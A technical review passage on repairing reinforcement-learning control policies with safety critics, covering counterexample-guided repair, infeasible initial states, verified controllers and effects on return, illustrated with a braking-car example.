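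In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, though, the true probability of failure is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't show how close a safe start comes to failing. Discounting also makes distant failures look unlikely. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value that Srinivasan and colleagues used according to Chen and colleagues, a failure that is certain to happen 20 steps ahead scores only 0.0008.

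Two other papers from 2020 changed how such critics learn. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the training loss that raises predicted risk for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. The critic then overestimates the probability of failure on average, which is safer than underestimating it. But it doesn't overestimate at every state, so it can still rate a particular counterexample as safe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic on recorded violations, similar to the data that repair starts with, before the main policy starts learning. Both papers also use the critic to filter actions at run time, which is closer to shielding than to repair.

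Chen and colleagues compared the two families of critics on two small control tasks with known correct answers. In one, a particle had to stay within a fixed range, and in the other, a simple car had to reach a circle. All critics learned from the same kind of randomly generated data. The score was the probability that a critic ranks a random safe state above a random unsafe one. The critic based on Fisac and colleagues' equation scored close to 1 on both tasks. SQRL did reasonably well with the particle but not with the car, and the conservative critic did worse than SQRL on both tasks.

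Distance-based critics scored better in the comparison, but they also received more information, since the other two received only whether a failure had occurred. The score also measures how well a critic ranks states, while repair depends on whether the critic's value is above or below zero. A critic that added 2 to every true value would rank all states perfectly but wrongly classify the start at 34 m as safe.

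Boetius and Leue define their critic as a signed minimum, but some of the methods they cite for training it, including SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics, predict probabilities instead. The constraint could be adapted, for example by requiring the predicted probability to be below some threshold. The recursion above, which uses the policy's own action, fits the signed-minimum definition more directly.

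### Repairing the critic and the policy in turn

Boetius and Leue split the removal of counterexamples into two optimisation problems. The first repairs the critic:

$$\min_{\tilde V}\ J(\tilde V) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde V(s_0) < 0 \ \text{ for all } s_0 \in S^c \text{ with } V(s_0) < 0.$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary training loss of the critic, and $S^c$ is the set of known counterexamples, some of which the current policy may already handle safely. The second problem repairs the policy:

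$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[G(s_0, \theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde V(s_0) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } s_0 \in S^c,$$

where $G(s_0,\theta)$ is the return from $s_0$ and the average covers all of $S_0$. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Simulate the policy from every state in $S^c$. If all are safe, stop.
2. Update the critic until it gives every remaining counterexample a negative value.
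3. Update the policy to maximize return while the critic's value is at least 0 on all of $S^c$.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the critic gives the 34 m start a value of +1 when the true value is −1. The policy then already satisfies its constraint, so the repair doesn't change it and the car keeps crashing. Ordinary critic training may leave this error in place, because $J$ is an average and one rare start hardly affects it. The hard constraint in the first problem forces the critic's value for this start below zero, so the policy no longer satisfies its own constraint.

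The constraints in the first problem do not prevent the critic from rating safe starts as unsafe. A critic that rates every start at −1 satisfies them all, and only the loss $J$ penalizes it. Rating safe starts as unsafe can lower return. The strict inequality also allows a rating of −0.000001, which a tiny change could push back above zero, so an implementation would need a margin.

A wrong critic cannot make the algorithm treat a known counterexample as removed when it is still there, because step 1 checks the real trajectory. It can only add unnecessary rounds or keep the algorithm from finishing. With the critic, constraint checks need simulation once per round instead of once per gradient step. This avoids only some of the simulation, because the objective includes the return, and estimating the return of a changed policy normally takes simulated episodes too.

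### Penalties and multipliers

Boetius and Leue suggest two standard ways to solve these problems with gradients. The $\ell_1$ penalty method turns the constraints into a deduction from the objective. For the policy, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[G(s_0,\theta)] - \mu \sum_{s_0 \in S^c} \max\{0,\, -\tilde V(s_0)\}.$$

A counterexample with a rating of −1 adds a penalty of $\mu$, and one with a positive rating adds no penalty. If the result still violates a constraint, the method raises $\mu$ and tries again.

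Suppose that each metre added to the car's threshold reduces return by one unit, and that a smooth critic's value for the start at 34 m is $\theta - 24$. Below 24 m, each added metre also reduces the $\ell_1$ penalty by $\mu$. If $\mu$ is less than 1, the optimiser keeps the threshold low and incurs the penalty. If $\mu$ is more than 1, it settles at exactly 24 m. With a squared penalty, it would always stop short, at $24 - \tfrac{1}{2\mu}$, and leave the constraint violated. This is why the $\ell_1$ form suits hard constraints, although its guarantee of an exact solution assumes that the problem is well behaved and the optimiser succeeds.

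Gradient descent/ascent gives each counterexample its own multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and works with

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}[G(s_0,\theta)] + \sum_i \lambda_i \tilde V(s_i).$$

Policy updates increase this expression, and multiplier updates decrease it. A multiplier therefore grows while its counterexample has a negative rating and shrinks once the rating is positive. In the example, the solution is $\theta = 24$ and $\lambda = 1$. But simple alternating updates tend to circle this point instead of settling on it, so stopping at an arbitrary moment may leave the threshold below 24 m. Damping or averaging can help.

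### How does the critic change the policy?

In the illustration, the critic's rating depended on the threshold $\theta$, but the critic that Boetius and Leue define does not depend on it. They do not discuss this difficulty, which follows from the form of their constraint.

The true safety value changes with $\theta$, because a different policy produces a different trajectory. The critic $\tilde V$ is a separate network with its own parameters, and its only input is the state. At a fixed $s_0$, it returns the same number whatever the policy does, so

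$$\frac{\partial \tilde V(s_0)}{\partial \theta} = 0.$$

Once the critic correctly rates the start at 34 m at −1, no value of $\theta$ can satisfy the policy step's constraint until the critic changes. Neither the penalty nor the multipliers can then push the policy in any direction, because the critic marks the start as unsafe without indicating how to change the policy to make it safe.

An action-value critic $Q(s,a)$ supplies a gradient. It predicts the safety value if the policy takes action $a$ now and follows its usual rule afterwards. With the policy's own action as input, the chain rule gives

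$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, Q\big(s, \pi_\theta(s)\big) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Updating the policy with the critic's gradient requires neither a simulator derivative nor a long product of gradients. Chen and colleagues train the safety policy in their racing system this way. In their particle task, the critic's gradient consistently pointed towards the correct safe action wherever safety was still possible. The critic had not learned reliable values in states where safety was no longer possible, because episodes ended at the first failure. This matters less for repair, since no policy can stay safe when it starts from such a state.

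However, a gradient applied only at the initial state corrects only the first action. The table shows the true action values for the car at 10 m/s with its original threshold of 20 m.

| Gap (m) | Roll on | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | −1 | 14 |
| 24 | −1 | 9 |
| 14 | −11 | −1 |

A gradient at the initial state affects only the decision at 34 m, not the fatal one at 24 m. Braking at 34 m saves the car, but a policy with a single threshold has to raise it to 34 m when 24 m would be enough, so the car stops 19 m from the wall instead of 9 m. In longer tasks, the first action may have almost no effect on a failure hundreds of steps later, so correcting it may not help.

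The natural fix is to apply $Q$ at every state along each failing trajectory. This requires simulating each counterexample once whenever the states need refreshing, but not differentiating through the simulation. Bharadhwaj et al. and Chen et al. already average over many visited states, not only initial ones. But an average over ordinary episodes would give rare counterexamples very little weight, so a repair method would have to ensure that states from failing trajectories are well represented.

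The critic could also close the gap by taking the policy's parameters as a second input, but this would need training data from many different policies. Alternatively, the policy could learn by trial and error with the safety value as an extra reward, which would need many more episodes. It is unclear from Boetius and Leue's equations which design they intended, and the choice could greatly affect both success and return.

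### The forgetting cycle

Boetius and Leue describe one way their algorithm could run forever. In the first round, the critic learns to recognise the original policy's counterexamples, and the policy changes. If the new policy still fails, the critic needs another update in the second round. This update may erase what the critic had learned about the original policy, because the constraint on the critic covers only the current policy's failures. The policy can then return to its original parameters, which the critic no longer rates as unsafe, and the cycle starts again.

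For example, suppose the first repair raises the car's threshold from 20 m to 22 m because the critic wrongly predicts that this is enough for the start at 34 m. After the next update, the critic rates 22 m as unsafe but no longer rates 20 m as unsafe. If 20 m has a higher return, the next repair goes back to it.

Their remedy is to keep the earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training problem, just as the outer loop keeps old counterexamples. This is sensible, but a critic that takes only the state as input can't use such data properly. The start at 34 m has a value of −1 under a threshold of 20 m and 9 under a threshold of 24 m. If both trajectories stay in the data, the critic has conflicting targets for the same input. Forcing the value to stay negative would make the critic rate a successful repair as a failure.

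An action-value critic can separate good decisions from bad ones, but Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from earlier, unsafe policies can make it too pessimistic, because a cautious action may appear in the data just before a reckless one. In an old record from the car example, rolling on at 34 m led to a crash. With the threshold at 24 m, rolling on at 34 m is harmless because the car brakes a second later.

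Training can avoid this by storing transitions instead of outcomes and recomputing the targets with the current policy's next action, as Thananjeyan et al. and Chen et al. do. The value of rolling on at 34 m then rises from −1 to 9. The value of rolling on at 24 m, the real mistake, stays at −1 because neither action can save the car at 14 m. Recomputing the targets should make the cycle less likely, but no proof rules it out for neural networks.

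### States outside the list

A critic that is right about every known counterexample can still be wrong about other starts. With a threshold of 24 m, the safety value drops from 9 to −0.99 within a centimetre of the start at 34 m. A smooth network trained on a few points will probably fit a gentle slope across this jump and rate some unsafe starts as safe. Such errors are most likely near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where the remaining counterexamples may lie. The outer search therefore still has to test the policy itself.

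### What have experiments shown?

Boetius and Leue's paper contains no experiment. It leaves evaluation to future work, along with a comparison against training methods that over-approximate the policy's behaviour. Boetius and Leue expect repair to give less cautious policies than those methods. A limited search for later preprints under the paper's title found no test of the algorithm, but could have missed one.

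The nearest tested relative repairs a policy together with a barrier function, which plays a role similar to that of the critic. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a function $B$ with three properties:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ at every initial state.
- $B(x) < 0$ at every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, its rate of change along the trajectory is at least $-B(x)$.

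The third property limits how fast $B$ can fall, so $B$ can approach zero but not drop below it. A trajectory that starts with $B \ge 0$ therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Unlike a safety critic, which predicts how an episode will end, a barrier function has conditions that a program can check from one moment to the next. Showing that they hold everywhere proves that the policy is safe.

Yu and colleagues assume that the system can be run but its equations are unknown. Their monitor follows the policy from sampled initial states and flags each state where the policy is unsafe or $B$ breaks one of its conditions. A second version also estimates how soon a violation could occur and can flag states in advance. The flagged states become new training data, and the method retrains both networks on a loss that sums the violations of the three conditions. Because the third condition depends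 on the policy's action, the policy gets a training signal at states throughout the trajectory, not only at its start.

The main experiment used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones. Its policy and barrier function came from an existing learning method. The monitor observed each of 1,000 flights 1,200 times, at 0.1-second intervals. The baseline monitored only the policy and retrained it on the unsafe states it had reached. The results are averages over 50 further flights.

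| Method | Flagged states | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with $B \ge 0$ | Time with the third condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Policy monitored alone | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Policy and barrier function monitored | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, three settings | 146–1,000 | 98.67–99.09% | 100% | 90.11–91.67% |

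In a two-minute flight, these figures mean about 7 seconds in the unsafe set before repair, 4 with the baseline and 1 with the joint method. The baseline improved less despite using more flagged states, so the amount of new data doesn't explain the difference. This is encouraging for repairing a policy together with a learned model of its safety.

The evidence for Boetius and Leue's algorithm is still indirect. The percentages measure the time spent in safe states, not the share of initial states that are safe. An average of one second of danger per flight could come from a few very bad flights or from a brief violation in nearly all of them, so the number of counterexamples removed is unknown. The repaired barrier function also violated its third condition about 9% of the time, so it did not prove the policy safe.

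Yu and colleagues did not report returns. In a supplementary drone experiment, they repaired a policy together with a barrier function and a Lyapunov function. The repaired policy was safer and reached its destination in fewer steps on average. They never saw repair make a policy worse, but they do not guarantee that it won't, and they recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

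## Can a policy be made safe from every initial state?

A policy can fail from an initial state because the policy is poor or because no policy could succeed from there. Repair helps only in the first case. If the set of initial states $S_0$ contains even one state from which failure is unavoidable, no policy is safe from every initial state.

### Infeasible initial states

In the braking example, the car needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s, so if it starts at that speed with less than 15 m to stop, it crashes under every policy. Such a start is infeasible, and work on robot motion uses the term "inevitable collision state". *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies this term to aircraft states from which every possible flight path eventually enters forbidden space.

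Every start in the original range of 30 to 40 m is feasible, because a threshold of 25 m is safe from all of them. Suppose the driver sometimes switches the controller on late, so that $S_0$ also includes a start at 12 m. The problem statement in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* allows this, because it requires only that every initial state lies in the safe set, and a car 12 m from the wall hasn't crashed yet. The repair loop would add this start to its list and never get past step 2. With gradient descent/ascent, the multiplier for this start would grow without limit, because no threshold satisfies its constraint.

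Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a state feasible if some policy stays safe from it forever. The set of all such states is the maximum feasible region. Any given policy can stay safe only from states in this region, so repair can at best produce a policy that is safe from all of them.

Under deterministic dynamics, a policy that is safe from every feasible initial state always exists in principle. Every feasible state has at least one action that leads to another feasible state, and a policy that always picks such an action never fails. However, a policy with one braking threshold, or a small neural network, may be too simple to pick such an action in every feasible state.

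A failed episode doesn't show whether its initial state is infeasible. With a threshold of 20 m, a car that starts at 14 m has gaps of 14, 4 and −1 m, which are also the last three gaps of a car that starts at 34 m. Both episodes end in the same crash, but only the car that started at 34 m could have stopped in time.

If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe episode proves that its start is feasible, because the same actions from the same start always produce the same trajectory. Once a car with a threshold of 24 m has stopped safely from 34 m, that start is known to be feasible, even if a later policy crashes from it. Proving a start infeasible means ruling out every possible sequence of actions. This is easy for the car, because no sequence is safer than braking at once, but a task with two actions and 50 steps has about a quadrillion sequences.

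Kresse and colleagues build up part of the infeasible region during repair. They start with the unsafe states and add a region after showing that no action sequence can keep the system safe from there. In one of their tasks, a car must not hit a slower car ahead. For starting distances up to 30 m, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without this step, 29 seconds with it, and 3 seconds when the method received the exact infeasible region in advance.

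If the method fails at the initial time step, it returns "unknown" rather than "infeasible", because the initial state may be infeasible, the verifier's over-approximation may be too coarse, or the search may have left out an action that would have worked. Two initial states that are each feasible alone can also conflict, because the controller must choose a single action for each cell of the state space.

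### Constrain, sample more often or exclude?

There are three ways to treat a start from which the policy fails, and their effects depend on whether the start is feasible.

| Treatment | Feasible start | Infeasible start |
|---|---|---|
| Require safety from it | The policy has to change until it is safe | The problem has no solution |
| Sample it more often in training | The policy gets more practice, with no guarantee | Training continues but wastes episodes |
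| Exclude it from $S_0$ | An avoidable failure remains | The rest of the problem may become solvable |

König and colleagues use extra sampling. When nobody knows which initial states are feasible, this method tolerates infeasible ones best, because training never depends on an impossible constraint.

Exclusion is the easiest treatment to abuse. For example, a barrier that keeps cars from starting closer than 35 m rules out starts that a better policy could handle. Exclusion is a legitimate way to complete a repair only if the start is infeasible and something keeps the deployed system out of it. For instance, the car's controller could stay off when the car is moving at 10 m/s with less than 15 m to go.

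Kresse and colleagues placed all their initial regions in the car-following task outside the known infeasible region, covering about 96% of the feasible states in the chosen range. This makes the repair problem solvable in principle. The proof does not cover the other 4% of feasible states, so a deployed car would have to avoid starting in those as well as in the infeasible region.

Sometimes no policy can keep the system out of unsafe states, as when someone pushes a robot towards a bystander. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore maximises return when safety is possible and otherwise minimises the worst harm.

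### Searching for the largest feasible set

If even one start is infeasible, training against the worst start can leave feasible starts unsafe. With the 12 m start in $S_0$, the lowest safety value is −3 for every threshold from 22 m upwards. Raising the threshold from 22 to 25 m therefore doesn't improve the worst case, although it would save every car that starts between 32 and 35 m.

So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the largest set of starts that one policy can handle:

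$$\max_{S' \subseteq S_0,\ \pi} |S'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(s_0) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } s_0 \in S',$$

where $V^\pi$ is the safety value under policy $\pi$. In the example, the solution is the range from 30 to 40 m, with a threshold such as 25 m. A start can also include settings such as road grip, which the policy observes, so heavy snow can make a start infeasible that is feasible on a dry road.

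Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, repeats five steps.

1. Run the current policy from a mixture of starts.
2. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward is −1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add every start that led to a safe episode to a permanent list of solved starts.
4. Train a classifier to predict which starts are feasible.
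5. Find a solved start from which the current policy is likely to fail, and add it to a rehearsal buffer.

The classifier has reliable positive examples but unreliable negative ones, since a failure may be the policy's fault. So and colleagues therefore train it on a mixture. A share $\alpha$ of the examples comes from the solved list, always with the label "feasible". The rest comes from recent episodes, with labels that depend on whether the policy stayed safe. A perfectly trained classifier would give start $s$ the score

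$$q(s) = \frac{\alpha\, d(s) + (1-\alpha)\, p(s)\,\rho(s)}{\alpha\, d(s) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho(s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is the density of the solved list at $s$, $\rho(s)$ is the density of recent episodes, and $p(s)$ is the probability that the current policy stays safe from $s$. An infeasible start is never on the solved list and never produces a safe episode, so its score is zero.

The classifier can wrongly rate a solved start as infeasible if the current policy has begun to fail from it every time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal densities, the start's score is 0.5, which just meets the cutoff that So and colleagues use. If recent episodes cover the start three times as densely as the solved list does, its score falls to 0.25, below the cutoff. This error partly corrects itself, because the method then samples the start more often.

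A feasible start that no policy has solved yet also scores zero, so the classifier can't tell it from an infeasible one. The method deals with this by exploring:

- 88% of episodes begin from starts that the classifier rates as infeasible.
- 10% begin from the rehearsal buffer.
- 2% begin from the ordinary distribution.

Like the list of old counterexamples in the repair loop, the rehearsal buffer stops new training from undoing earlier successes. But it contains only initial states that some earlier policy has handled, so it can't include infeasible ones.

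The explored starts include infeasible ones, which can use up a lot of training. In one toy task, 90% of ordinary starts are easy, 9.99% are infeasible and 0.01% are hard but feasible. Once the policy has solved all the easy starts, a perfect classifier would leave one hard start for every 999 infeasible ones in the exploration pool. The hard starts would then come up about nine times as often as under ordinary sampling, but nearly all exploration would still be wasted on infeasible ones.

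### How much does this exploration help?

So and colleagues tested the method on the toy task, a driving task, a simulated aircraft and two robots (a hopper and a cheetah) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They also used two lunar-lander tasks with camera images as input. They compared the method with eight other ways of choosing training starts, from uniform sampling to adversaries that search for hard cases. Every method used the same learning algorithm and reward, so the choice of starts was the main difference.

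Feasibility-Guided Exploration had the highest safety rate overall. On hard starts, it covered over 50% more than the best existing method. In the hopper task, the robot can fall through a small gap between two platforms. Midway through training, about a third of episodes began at this gap, and the final policy stayed safe there. A competing method, which samples starts where its value estimates disagree, still failed at the gap.

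When calculating safety rates, So and colleagues counted a start as feasible if any tested method, in any run, stayed safe when starting there. The rates exclude starts from which every method failed, so a rate near 100% doesn't mean that the policy stays safe from nearly all feasible starts. The definition makes the comparison fair to all methods, and it's hard to see how to do better without computing the feasible region exactly.

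In the driving task, So and colleagues also found that coverage fell sharply when they removed exploration from the method. Without rehearsal, the policy lost more of the starts that uniform sampling could solve, and training on the toy task became unstable. Replacing the classifier with a model of how densely the solved starts are distributed also reduced coverage. Adding a standard curiosity reward to uniform sampling helped slightly, but much less than Feasibility-Guided Exploration did.

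The main experiments have a safety objective and no task reward, so they don't measure a trade-off with return. An additional test on the toy task added a reward for using little control effort and paired the method with two safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both achieved better combinations of reward and coverage with it than with uniform sampling, but one toy task is weak evidence about return. The method also trains new policies instead of repairing existing ones. Its most useful contribution to repair is the sampling scheme, which concentrates on initial states where the policy fails without assuming that all of them are feasible.

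### Proofs for every start, with several controllers

Feasibility-Guided Exploration doesn't prove its policies safe. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers that a verifier could prove safe for a fixed number of steps $K$ from every state in a chosen initial region. The proofs apply to a neural network that approximates the real system.

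One method divides the initial region into small boxes and begins with a horizon of one step. The verifier bounds the states that the policy can reach from each box, and training penalises any overlap between these bounds and the unsafe set. The horizon then grows one step at a time. A buffer keeps the boxes that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that training for step 30 doesn't undo safety at step 10.

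Some boxes may still lack a proof at the end. Wu and colleagues group these by the type of violation, such as which obstacle the drone might hit, and fine-tune a copy of the policy for each group. They repeat this until every box has a controller with a proof. In operation, the system looks up the box that contains its initial state and uses the matching controller. The procedure would never finish if a box contained an initial state from which no policy could stay safe for $K$ steps.

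| Task | Proven steps | Controllers | Region proven with one controller | Average return | Best baseline return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 1 | 100% | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 2 | – | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 4 | 97.6% | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 2 | 96.9% | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone | 15 | more than 1 | 74.7% | 122 | 145 |

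With the controllers in the table, the proofs cover the whole initial region in every task. None of the five baseline safe reinforcement-learning methods had a proof for the whole region for more than 14 steps. The extra controllers mattered most for the 3D drone, where a single controller left a quarter of the region unproven.

The resulting system's action depends on both the current state and where the episode began, so it is not a policy in the sense used so far. Two drones in the same state may act differently if they started in different places. In principle one policy would be enough, but training and verifying several controllers for smaller regions is evidently easier.

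Return was 44% lower than the best baseline's in lane following and 16% lower for the 3D drone. In the other tasks, it was higher or at most 3% lower. The baseline with the highest return on the 3D drone failed from about 12% of sampled starts, so some of its extra return may have come from taking risks. The baselines were also separately trained policies, not the same policy before safety training, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a repair changes return.

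### Safe for how long?

A proof that a policy is safe for $K$ steps can guarantee very little if $K$ is small. A car that never brakes is provably safe for three seconds from every start between 30 and 40 m, but it always hits the wall afterwards. The horizon also changes which starts are feasible. Over one second, even a start at 14 m is feasible, because the crash comes a second later.

The drones in Wu and colleagues' experiments take a step every 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight in 2D and 0.3 seconds in 3D. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a proof of permanent safety. They also sampled ten million starts per task and found no failures over full episodes of 500 steps. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would pass a random test of ten million about 30% of the time.

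Boetius and Leue's formal problem also has a finite horizon, so even a verifier that found no counterexamples would prove safety only up to that horizon. A proof can extend to all future time if the set of reachable states stops growing. Kresse and colleagues check whether the states reachable at the next step all lie within those reachable at the current step. If they do, and no state reachable so far is unsafe, the system can never become unsafe. All their repairs in the car-following task passed this check within 200 steps.

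### When the dynamics are random

With random dynamics, the initial state no longer determines the trajectory. One safe episode may have been lucky, so it no longer proves that some policy is reliably safe from that initial state. So and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, whose list of solved initial states relies on deterministic dynamics.

Suppose the brakes have a 1% chance of failing to slow the car in any given second. Even if the car starts braking immediately at 40 m, it crashes about once in a million trips, because the brakes may fail three times in a row. From 30 m, two failures are enough, so the best possible crash rate is about one in 10,000. Both starts are infeasible if safety means never crashing, but only the 30 m start is infeasible if safety allows one crash in 100,000 trips.

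Unbounded noise generally causes the same difficulty. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) explains that permanent safety with probability one is hard to guarantee under Gaussian noise, and instead bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a finite time. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) relaxes its safety requirement in the same way.

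Once safety is a probability, "from every initial state" can mean two different things:

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid s_0) \ge p \ \text{ for every } s_0 \in S_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr_{s_0 \sim \rho}(\text{safe}) \ge p.$$

The condition on the left must hold for each start separately. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this form, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller together with a certificate that proves a similar bound for reaching a goal safely. The condition on the right averages over starts drawn from a distribution $\rho$, so it can hold even if a few starts always lead to a crash. Counterexample-guided repair aims to eliminate such starts, so the left-hand condition is its natural extension.

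Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, a team that includes Wu and Vorobeychik, use the average form for systems with unknown and possibly random dynamics. They learn a model of the system and measure its errors on 1,000 recorded trajectories. From these errors they compute a band around each predicted trajectory that should contain the real one 90% of the time. A start passes if its whole band avoids the unsafe set. If $v$ of $N$ sampled starts pass, the probability of staying safe over the horizon is at least

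$$\left(\frac{v}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate of the bands and $\delta$ allows for unlucky sampling. Ma and colleagues use $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is only about 83%. The theorem also assumes that the bands are reliable for each individual start, whereas standard conformal prediction, the statistical method behind them, guarantees this only on average over starts.

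In CartPole, Ma and colleagues' policies kept a useful safety bound for at least 50 steps, compared with at most 20 for the five baselines. In other tasks, some baselines earned more reward but were much less safe. Two baselines also had good bounds over long horizons in the drone tasks, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still, which earned it next to no reward.

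## How does retraining on counterexamples change the return?

A drone that hovers in place is safe but useless, so a good repair also has to keep the return high. A safety constraint can't raise the best achievable return, because it only rules out policies. But the policy under repair is rarely the best one, so repair can raise or lower its return.

### Why can the return go either way?

Write $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ for the policy's expected return before and after repair, $J^*$ for the highest return that any policy can reach, and $J_{\text{safe}}$ for the highest return that a safe policy can reach. Then

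$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = (J^* - J_{\text{old}}) - (J^* - J_{\text{safe}}) - (J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{new}}).$$

- $J^* - J_{\text{old}}$ is the original policy's room for improvement.
- $J^* - J_{\text{safe}}$ is the price of safety.
- $J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{new}}$ is the shortfall, meaning the return that the repair loses beyond what safety requires.

The return rises if the room for improvement is larger than the price of safety and the shortfall together.

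Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) prove in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if the original policy already earns the highest possible reward on every trajectory, a corrected trajectory earns the same or less. At the state where the repair changes the action, the old action was the best one for reward, so no other action can do better. This is a strong assumption, since training rarely finds an optimal policy.

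How much return is lost by making a policy safe depends on the task. In CartPole, safety requires no loss of return if some policy can balance the pole from every start, because that policy is safe and also earns the maximum return. In other tasks, some starts have no safe route to the goal. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which an agent can reach the goal only through an unsafe cell, so a safe agent never reaches it. From the cell before the unsafe one, going through earns 7 points in total, while standing still loses 2 points per step.

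In experiments with robots carrying a package together, a platoon of cars, and an ant-like robot with a separate controller for each leg, testing found 437 counterexamples. Retraining with the task reward still in place removed 392 of them. For the remaining 45, the researchers dropped the task reward close to danger, which removed another 35. In the package task, some robots then stood still and balanced the package instead of carrying it forward. The last ten began in states from which failure was unavoidable. The 392 earlier corrections may also have lowered the return, because a safe route to the goal can be slower than an unsafe one.

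### Return in the braking example

Suppose the car's return is the number of metres it travels, including any past the wall. Every start between 30 and 40 m is equally likely. The table leaves out the exact ends of each range because they have probability zero.

| Threshold | Distance from starts at 30–35 m | Distance from starts at 35–40 m | Mean return | Share of starts that crash | Mean return if each crash costs 20 |
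|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 35 m | 35 m | 35 | half | 25 |
| 25 m | 25 m | 35 m | 30 | none | 30 |
| 30 m | 25 m | 25 m | 25 | none | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 25 m lowers the mean return by 5 m. All of the loss comes from cars that used to crash, which now each travel 10 m less. Since 25 m is the lowest safe threshold, no safe policy of this kind can avoid the loss.

Raising the threshold from 25 to 30 m lowers the return by another 5 m and prevents no crashes. The entire loss comes from cars that start between 35 and 40 m from the wall, which were already safe. A pessimistic critic can cause this loss if it keeps rating the known counterexamples as unsafe until the threshold reaches 30 m, because the policy step then raises the threshold past 25 m. The policy has only one threshold, so every other car brakes earlier too.

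The average return doesn't distinguish between the two losses. Telling them apart would require separate returns for starting states where the policy used to fail and those where it was already safe, but the studies below don't report the returns separately.

If each crash costs 20, the same repair raises the mean return from 25 to 30. In general, a crash cost of $k$ gives a threshold $\theta$ between 20 and 25 m a mean return of

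$$55 - \theta - \frac{k\,(25 - \theta)}{10}.$$

Each extra metre of threshold reduces distance by one unit and crash penalties by $k/10$, so repair raises the return whenever $k$ is more than 10. Repair still doesn't produce the best policy for this reward. Metres past the wall count, so in a long enough episode a car that never braked would get a higher return than any car in the table, and only the safety constraint rules that policy out.

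Half of all starts crash in this example, so the repair has a large effect on the average return. When failures are rare, the effect is tiny. König and colleagues, for example, found 12 failures in 100 million sampled starts of a CartPole policy. Even if each failure lost all 500 points of an episode, removing them would change the average return by only 0.00006 points. The repair therefore doesn't have to lower the return noticeably, and if the return falls a lot, the repair must have changed what happens from other starts.

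### How does VESPA retrain a policy?

The studies in the rest of this section retrain policies on counterexamples, but none uses the safety critic proposed in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*. Their policies learn from simulated episodes and, in one case, from recorded examples of safe behaviour. The results therefore show how retraining on counterexamples can affect return, but not how much further an inaccurate critic would reduce it.

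König and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compared their method, VESPA, with a control that differs from it in only one respect. VESPA repairs policies that are decision trees. Each branch of a tree compares one state variable with a fixed number, and each leaf holds an action, so the tree divides the state space into boxes and takes the same action everywhere inside a box. This makes a tree easier to verify than a neural network.

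The method repeats four steps.

1. **Verify.** The verifier starts with the set of all initial states and cuts it along the edges of the tree's boxes. It moves each piece one step forward with that piece's action, computes a region that is certain to contain the result, and cuts again. It continues until some piece violates the safety requirement or the episode reaches step 200.
2. **Trace back.** Each piece carries a record of its past actions. The method reverses these actions, starting from the part of the piece that broke the requirement, to find an earlier region that leads to the failure.
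3. **Retrain.** Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions and half start in ordinary initial states. Each round lasts 100,000 simulator steps and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
4. **Accept or reject.** A new CartPole policy replaces the old one if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps. In MountainCarContinuous, the new policy has to be safe from a larger share of starts.

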